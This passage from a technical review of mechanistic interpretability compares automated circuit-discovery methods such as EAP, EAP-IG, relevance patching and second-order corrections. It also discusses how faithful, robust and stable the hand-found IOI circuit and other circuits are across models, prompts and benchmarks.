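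Hanna and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and true patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the corrupted model and 1 is the full model, and looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher than EAP on small Greater-Than circuits, and at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size when the task was to name a capital's country. The gap was larger on hypernymy, where the model must continue "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems". At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence matched the full model, while EAP got only halfway. True patching did worse than EAP-IG there, so Hanna and colleagues think the EAP-IG circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer.

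The correction didn't help on IOI. With logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits found by true patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap didn't appear with KL divergence.

It isn't obvious why EAP-IG does better on the other tasks. Its scores correlate more strongly with true patching than EAP's do, above 0.8 on every task, but its total error isn't consistently smaller, and its ranking over all edges is further from the true one. It does agree better with true patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which seem to matter most for faithfulness.

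### Overlap without faithfulness

EAP's circuits share many components with the hand-found ones, but Hanna and colleagues show that this overlap isn't enough evidence that the method works. Their clearest case is subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb such as "are". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose came from heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. Such a head receives only corrupted input, so its output carries nothing useful. Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, which left no circuit at all at 100 and 200 edges. EAP also scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and a circuit can't be very faithful without that edge.

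Overlap measures count every edge equally, so a circuit could contain nearly every component in the reference and still fail because it lacks one essential connection, while another with less overlap could succeed. Overlap between circuits for different tasks has the same weakness. The hypernymy and capitals circuits had a node overlap of 0.58 on the Jaccard index. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Since overlap is the same in both directions, it can't predict both results.

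Very high and very low overlap are still informative. Node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all the pairs of tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested. Intermediate overlap is not very informative, which matters when comparing a circuit in a new model with a known one, because partial overlap is a likely result. Faithfulness is also limited, because many different circuits can reach the same score. Hanna and colleagues recommend also checking what the components do.

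### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient. Its method, relevance patching, multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean values by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining the outputs of neural networks. This technique starts with the model's output and passes credit for it backwards through the layers, using a separate rule for each type of operation. The rules are designed to stop credit from disappearing or being counted twice.

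The method runs an ordinary backward pass but treats some quantities as constants. It holds each head's attention weights at their clean values, so credit flows only through the information that the head copies. It also fixes the scaling factor in the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each component. It treats the nonlinear activation function in each MLP block as multiplication by a fixed factor.

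The last rule would also fix the example with the flat gradient. Since 2e − e² equals e × (2 − e), the method would hold the second factor at its clean value of 1, which makes the coefficient 1 and the score −1, matching the true effect. The match is exact because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.25 and the score would be −0.5, so this rule is also an approximation.

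Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their estimates with true patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, two sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2, and Gemma 2 2B. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, not individual edges. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with true patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because the rules for attention need more work.

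In GPT-2 Small, the new estimates were noticeably better for the first MLP block, which works as a kind of extended embedding. Syed and colleagues' worst errors also involved the embeddings, as did the edge that EAP missed on subject-verb agreement. The plain gradient seems to be less accurate at the start of the network.

Relevance patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. The nodes in these circuits were sparse autoencoder features, not heads and MLP blocks. However, someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture, so applying relevance patching to a new kind of model takes some work that EAP avoids.

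### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. If δ is the difference between the corrupted and clean values and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the estimate becomes

∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the example with the flat gradient, δ is −1 and the second derivative is −2. The first term is 0 and the second is ½ × 1 × (−2) = −1, so the corrected estimate is −1, which is exact because the metric is quadratic. A real network has further terms that the correction leaves out. Calculating the whole Hessian would take far too much compute, but the formula uses only its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass.

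Most of the curvature that causes the error is downstream of the component being patched. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of MLP neurons' own activation functions with the curvature of the whole path from the neurons to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors of over 750%, worse than no correction.

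The added term can overshoot when the clean and corrupted values are far apart, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several small steps and apply the correction at each one. For several of their tasks, the table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The factual task is to complete a factual sentence. For this task and Greater-Than, they corrupted prompts by replacing one token with a random one.

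| Model | Task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

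The correction works well on IOI, except in Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error. It helps little on the factual task. Zhang and Wang's headline figures are higher because they are medians over all heads. In Pythia-410M on factual prompts, the median error fell by 72%, but the error on the five most important heads fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%.

An error of this kind can make a search miss an important head. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a search that kept the top 26 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, though Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head, so a better score doesn't guarantee the right label.

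The size of the second term relative to the first also indicates which estimates to distrust. If the ratio is small, the linear approximation is probably good enough. If it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the heads with a ratio of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the compute. The ratio is a less precise warning in Pythia-410M, where a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

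### Discovery without corrupted prompts

All these methods still need a corrupted prompt for every clean one, and the choice of corruption can change the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice in *Beyond Patching* by using paraphrases instead. They assume that gradients for different wordings of the same prompt share a part that belongs to the task, and that the rest is noise from the wording.

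The method uses 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for every paraphrase and averages the five results. It then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the attention weights and the MLP weights of each layer separately, and keeps the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way across examples and the head has a large share of the main directions.

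Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. On the six GPT-2 Small tasks in their main comparison, they corrupted the top-ranked heads and measured how quickly performance fell. The method's rankings did about as well as or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG, and on four tasks they beat both within the top ten heads. On IOI, the method's ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit, as were EAP-IG's.

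The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, but not the edges between them. A person still has to supply a metric and suitable paraphrases, and the assumption behind the method holds better for some tasks than for others. For one version of subject-verb agreement, the average distance between the gradients of two paraphrases was 13% of the distance between different examples. For IOI it was 57%, and for a task about the colours of objects it was 81%, so a lot of the variation there comes from the wording. Zhang and colleagues see the method as a complement to patching, and suggest using its results to choose what to patch.

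### A common benchmark

These methods are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, with one of its two tracks devoted to finding circuits. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component or edge. The benchmark then measures faithfulness across the range of sizes, which doesn't require a hand-found circuit. Researchers can try a method on a public test set, but leaderboard rankings use a private one.

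The benchmark uses two measures. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve when a method selects the edges that help performance the most, and higher values are better. CMD measures how far the curve is from 1, the full model's level, when the method selects edges by the size of their effect in either direction, so lower values are better. Zhang and Wang ran EAP, EAP-IG and their own correction on the public test set, and the table gives their results with CPR first and CMD second. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and ARC-Easy is a set of simple science questions.

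| Model | Task | EAP | EAP-IG | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 1.19 / 0.0352 | 1.83 / 0.0321 | 2.11 / 0.0245 | 2.24 / 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | IOI | 0.27 / 0.0407 | 1.64 / 0.0192 | 1.57 / 0.0181 | 1.76 / 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MCQA | 0.86 / 0.0857 | 1.15 / 0.0703 | 0.95 / 0.0597 | 1.33 / 0.0270 |
| Gemma 2 2B | IOI | 1.28 / 0.0445 | 3.29 / 0.0541 | 1.35 / 0.0509 | 2.15 / 0.0544 |
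| Gemma 2 2B | MCQA | 1.47 / 0.0705 | 1.58 / 0.0779 | 1.80 / 0.0924 | 1.97 / 0.0509 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC-Easy | 1.43 / 0.0368 | 1.60 / 0.0433 | 1.76 / 0.0238 | 1.94 / 0.0168 |

EAP-IG scores higher than EAP on CPR in every case, but a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. Most of these scores are above 1, so the circuits outperform the model, as some of ACDC's did with the logit difference. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits average more than three times the model's own level. CMD is the better guide to how the model itself works, and EAP has better CMD scores than EAP-IG on all three Gemma tasks.

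The five-step correction beats both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six rows. The exception is IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP has the lowest CMD of all four methods, even though the correction had reduced the error for individual heads on that task. More accurate scores for single parts evidently don't always produce a more faithful circuit, perhaps because the parts interact. Zhang and Wang ran these tests on their own method and left out the benchmark's Llama models.

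Other teams entered the benchmark through a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies were particularly effective for finding circuits: combining several sets of results (ensembling) and filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.

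## Tests of the hand-found circuit itself

Most scores for automated methods on IOI measure agreement with the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, so they are only as reliable as that circuit. Wang and colleagues put its faithfulness at 87%. Other researchers have since tested the circuit with different measurements, different prompts and stricter statistics, and their results only partly support it.

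### How the score depends on the measurement

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it, which they do in different ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Some studies replace a component's whole output, others only what travels along particular edges. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from one corrupted prompt. Some studies also treat each token position separately.

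Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads with averages, so each head in the circuit kept connections that aren't in the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied the test on IOI and got these results.

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Patch in values from corrupted prompts instead of averages | lower |
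| Treat all token positions alike | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that name "John" before "Mary" | higher than with "Mary" first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

The test that most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described replaces edges and keeps token positions separate. The median score on this test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model.

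The scores also vary a lot between prompts. In some tests, the middle half of the scores spanned about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be this high when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%.

The choice of replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. Averages and corrupted prompts preserve whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name comes next. Zeros erase that too, so a circuit tested with zeros must also contain the parts that make the model output a name. Miller and colleagues did not test the IOI circuit with zeros, but they compared averages with corrupted prompts on a task where Pythia-2.8B must name an athlete's sport out of three. Replacing everything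 with averages left about 33% of the answers correct, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport left 0% correct, because those values point to a wrong answer.

The size of the circuit also depends on the required faithfulness score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in a standard model and in one made more robust by adversarial training. The standard model needed 1,000 edges for 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. The robust model needed only 2,000 for 95%. A circuit with 87% faithfulness could therefore be missing most of the edges needed to reach 95%.

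### Prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit can match the full model well on average and still fail badly on some prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. For each of three tasks, they measured the KL divergence between the two outputs on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They first paired the prompts at random, so the place and the object could differ as well as the names. They then repeated the test with pairs that differ only in the names, as in earlier work.

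| Task | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | random | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | random | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-Than | random | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have a lot of fun at the house, and the last sentence begins "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model continues with "Stephen". The circuit's top answer is "Jacob", with almost 700 times the probability of its second answer. The KL divergence between the two outputs is about 7. If the full model were certain of its answer, that would mean the circuit gave the same answer a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.

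Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst-matched prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst prompts do. But two of the other three are about a basketball, and all ten contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording may matter as much as the object.

The random pairs are a harsher test, and arguably an unfair one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend them by arguing that the explanation of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing these should do no harm. In the worst cases, however, the circuit's top answer is usually "them", which fits the corrupted prompt, where a third person gives something to the other two. Wang and colleagues only set out to explain how the model chooses between two names, whereas the KL divergence also counts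 every other word. Their narrower aim doesn't explain the failures on the matched pairs, where the circuit often chooses the wrong name.

### Stricter statistical tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote down what an ideal circuit would have to do and turned it into three tests.

1. **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. Shi and colleagues allowed a range of 40% to 60%, but the IOI circuit had the higher logit difference on only 24% of prompts.
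2. **Independence.** With the circuit disabled, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. For IOI they were not (p = 0.01).
3. **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than one that is there for no reason. To get such edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them. The IOI circuit contained edges that did no better.

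The IOI and Greater-Than circuits both failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and about half of the Greater-Than edges with little effect on faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed more edges, which is plausible in a circuit where some heads make the right answer less likely.

These tests are very strict, and with enough prompts, almost any approximation of a model would fail the first two. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, so its score is not luck. Disabling it also did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. But when they used corrupted prompts, disabling the circuit did more damage than disabling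 the entire model, so this kind of damage alone is not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The usual explanation of the IOI circuit is that it drops the repeated name and outputs the other one. That shouldn't work on a prompt that mentions Mary a second time, for example by adding "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", because both names then occur twice. GPT-2 Small still gives "Mary" a probability of about 89% when the only options are "Mary" and "John". In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated how the model does this, using 200 prompts of this kind and 200 in which "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives the logit differences.

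| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model performs worse on the new prompts, but the original circuit does not. The circuit's stable performance is an artefact of the test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the duplicate-token and induction heads to the output. The test replaces the corresponding paths from every other word, including the second "Mary", with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which effectively gives the circuit the answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

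Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding 10 edges for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. The scores then fell below the full model's, to a faithfulness of 77% and 79%. All 26 heads stayed in the circuit, and the edge overlap with the original was 92% for the first kind of prompt and 85% for the second. Overlap was bound to be high because they only added to the original circuit. But they also found the same heads when they repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on the new prompts.

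So the list of heads holds up better on these prompts than the explanation. The rule "drop the repeated name" doesn't determine which of two repeated names to drop, and Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how the model decides. Previous-token head 2.2 seems to play a part. It attends mostly to whichever name comes first in the sentence, and both the full model and the new circuit do better when that name is "Mary".

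### Families of prompts

The hand-found circuit covers both orders of the names, but the order matters even for standard prompts. Miller and colleagues got different faithfulness scores for the two orders. The method in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) needed a separate dataset for each, because it lines up matching parts of different sentences and the two orders put those parts in different places.

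*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging over prompts. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each head that attends from one token to another, it splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output into the directions that the head uses to compute attention. It ranks these pieces by their influence and removes them one at a time until the head no longer attends strongly to that token. The components that wrote the removed pieces join the circuit, and the method repeats these steps for any heads among them. ACC++ explains where heads attend, but doesn't directly explain what they copy.

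On IOI, the circuits for individual prompts fall into clear groups. In GPT-2 Small the groups depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Heads receive different information in different groups, so the model apparently has more than one way of identifying the right name. Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages and found many of the same components, but the information passing between them was often specific to the language. A reference circuit that lists only heads and edges can't show these differences.

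If the hand-found circuit is a blend of several circuits, a search that uses only one kind of prompt could correctly leave out some of its edges.

### A bad method or a bad answer key

When an automated search finds a different circuit from the hand-found one, either could be wrong. For example, Hsu and colleagues report "significant but not perfect agreement" with the IOI paper, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which circuit is wrong.

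Shi and colleagues' results suggest how far a perfect search could fall short of a perfect score. If 20% of the reference edges are unnecessary, a search that correctly leaves them out has a true positive rate of at most 80%. If it also finds the parts that the model needs for prompts about kisses and necklaces, those count as false positives. The reference edges also differ between papers. Nainani and colleagues count 110 edges in the original circuit, whereas the version that Conmy and colleagues used to score ACDC has 1,041.

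The MIB benchmark scores methods by faithfulness instead, but those scores still depend on how the benchmark disables the parts of the model outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues show that this choice can change faithfulness scores considerably.

Some parts of the hand-found circuit are more trustworthy than others. Nainani and colleagues found the same main heads on new prompts. Franco and colleagues used a method without patching and found circuits that overlap heavily with those from path patching, ACDC and EAP. A search that misses every name mover in GPT-2 Small has therefore probably failed. Disagreement about individual edges or minor heads is much weaker evidence that a search has failed.

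### Models with known circuits

Search methods can instead be tested on models whose circuits are known in advance, such as the compiled tracr models that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. Shi and colleagues examined two tracr circuits, and both passed all three strict tests. They passed the first by construction, because they perform identically to the full model.

Even in these models, the correct circuit depends on which values are patched in. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros but not when it used corrupted inputs, and Miller and colleagues explain why. In the model that computes the proportion of x's in a list, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so patching in corrupted values changes nothing and the edge is unnecessary. Patching in zeros erases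 the positions, which makes the edge necessary. Conmy and colleagues' reference contained the edges needed with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed with corrupted inputs instead, and adapted SP and HISP to score edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues could work out the correct reference by reading the program, which nobody can do for GPT-2 Small.

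However, compiled models may be too unlike trained ones. The proportion model has only two layers with one attention head each, and one head does nothing. Every edge in its circuit matters, while GPT-2 Small has backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. A search could do perfectly on compiled models and still fail to handle these complications.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports tests on small transformers trained on a task with two known rules. A cue in the prompt indicates whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs. The researchers disabled components directly to confirm that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and their ACDC-based analysis then detected the difference. These models learned their weights in training,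 as GPT-2 Small did, but they are small and the task is artificial. The researchers also knew only which groups of components each rule relied on, so the models can be used to test whether a search distinguishes two mechanisms, but not whether it finds every edge.

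## How much results vary between runs, inputs and retrained copies

Two searches of the same model can return different circuits, so a difference between the circuits found in two models is evidence of different mechanisms only if it is larger than the difference between repeated searches of one model. Researchers have found that circuits and their components often change a lot with new prompts, new settings and retraining.

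### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much EAP-IG's circuits depend on the particular prompts in a dataset. They made 100 bootstrap samples, each as large as the original dataset and drawn from its prompts at random, with repeats allowed. They ran the whole search on each sample and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. They also ran the search on new datasets of the same kind. In the table, error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

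| Model | Task | Overlap, resampled | Error, resampled | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
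| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.39 share about 56 edges. The low overlaps for IOI in the Llama models are weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be, because those circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. The Greater-Than results are better evidence, since the error there is about 20% and the overlap is still as low as 0.33.

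Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small meets this standard, while the IOI circuit in the same model does not.

Some of this variation comes from the model and some from how an edge's effect is estimated. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 Small separately, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, while for EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but a small error can still move an edge across the cut-off that the search applies to the ranking.

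The settings can affect the result more than the data does. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG combined scores across prompts differently and patched in different values. One returned 10 edges and the other 28, and their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only 3. Their errors were still nearly equal, at 20% and 19%.

Even when the data and settings vary, the circuits come from a small part of the network. Méloux and colleagues varied both together to produce 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them.

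### A steadier estimate, and the effect of wording

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation to the formula for EAP-IG. That formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value, which gives every step along the path equal weight, even if nearly all the change happens in one of them. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in that step. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and eₖ is the edge's value there, the score is

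CEAP score = Σ gₖ · (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ)

Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 1. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and gets 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, the actual change in the metric.

Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

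A better formula can't remove differences that come from the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. Paraphrasing changed circuits less in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues (the average overlap was 0.80), perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

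### Several correct circuits

Some variation would remain even with unlimited prompts and exact scores, because a network can have more than one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions (simple rules for combining true and false inputs). The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. The researchers found several circuits reproducing the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms fitting the same network.

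If two circuits share few edges, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the search may have found different parts of one mechanism that has redundant paths. Only testing what each circuit can do will distinguish these cases.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a test that keeps the task fixed and varies how common the words in the prompts are. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten distractors, and then the same five tokens again. The model must predict the target next. Induction heads continue this kind of repetition. In the corrupted prompt, random tokens replace the second copy of the five tokens.

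The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. They added a control condition that mixes the bands and samples common words more often. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one threshold per model using only the control condition and kept it for all of that model's circuits.

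In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Pythia-70M is a weaker test because the full model got only 30% to 67% of the answers right. In all five models, corrupting the circuit's edges and leaving the rest intact reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The circuits for different bands appear to differ in which edges they include. The table gives the average overlap between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands. It also gives the share of the full circuit's accuracy that remains with only the edges found in all five conditions.

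| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from two searches within one word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385, and circuits from different bands overlap by about 0.37. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny. A researcher who ran one search per band would see only the second figure, and could easily mistake it for evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Changing the search method makes a larger difference, with EAP-IG's circuits overlapping with ACDC's by only 0.28 in that model.

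The circuits also work about equally well on words from other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough to perform the task well, but those found in at least three were. In the four larger models, this larger set closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the smaller set and the full circuit. ACDC keeps some redundant routes and drops others, and small differences between prompts can evidently change which ones it keeps.

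The researchers also added "band-specific" edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred, compared with 81% in Pythia-70M. But it isn't clear which edges they added. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. If the added edges included some that several bands share, the high transfer is less surprising.

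The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on ACDC's circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into the run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Word frequency has some effect on when the model's prediction settles and on how well circuits transfer. The prediction settles after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. Still, the smaller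 circuits leave out connections that the model needs for some rare words.

### Scoring edges or whole components

The result also depends on what a test counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to C. An edge-level test gives C the corrupted version of A's output, while a source-level test gives C the clean version, because it keeps all of A's outgoing edges if at least one is in the circuit.

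Source-level tests, which test whole components instead of individual edges, can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions give about 12% accuracy when tested at edge level and about 97% at source level. In Pythia-70M, the source-level test adds 22 percentage points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that most circuit studies use source-level tests. These tests also can't distinguish two circuits that start from the same components but connect them differently.

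The extra connections can also lower the score, as they did in Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, perhaps because some heads there push the model's output away from the right answer.

### A control with two mechanisms

High transfer would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the tests couldn't detect separate ones. The researchers checked this with their small transformers trained on two known rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised list. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and disabling the MLP blocks in those same layers damaged only the memorised answers.

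In these six models, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that differ this clearly, though a mechanism in a pretrained model may be much harder to separate from other mechanisms.

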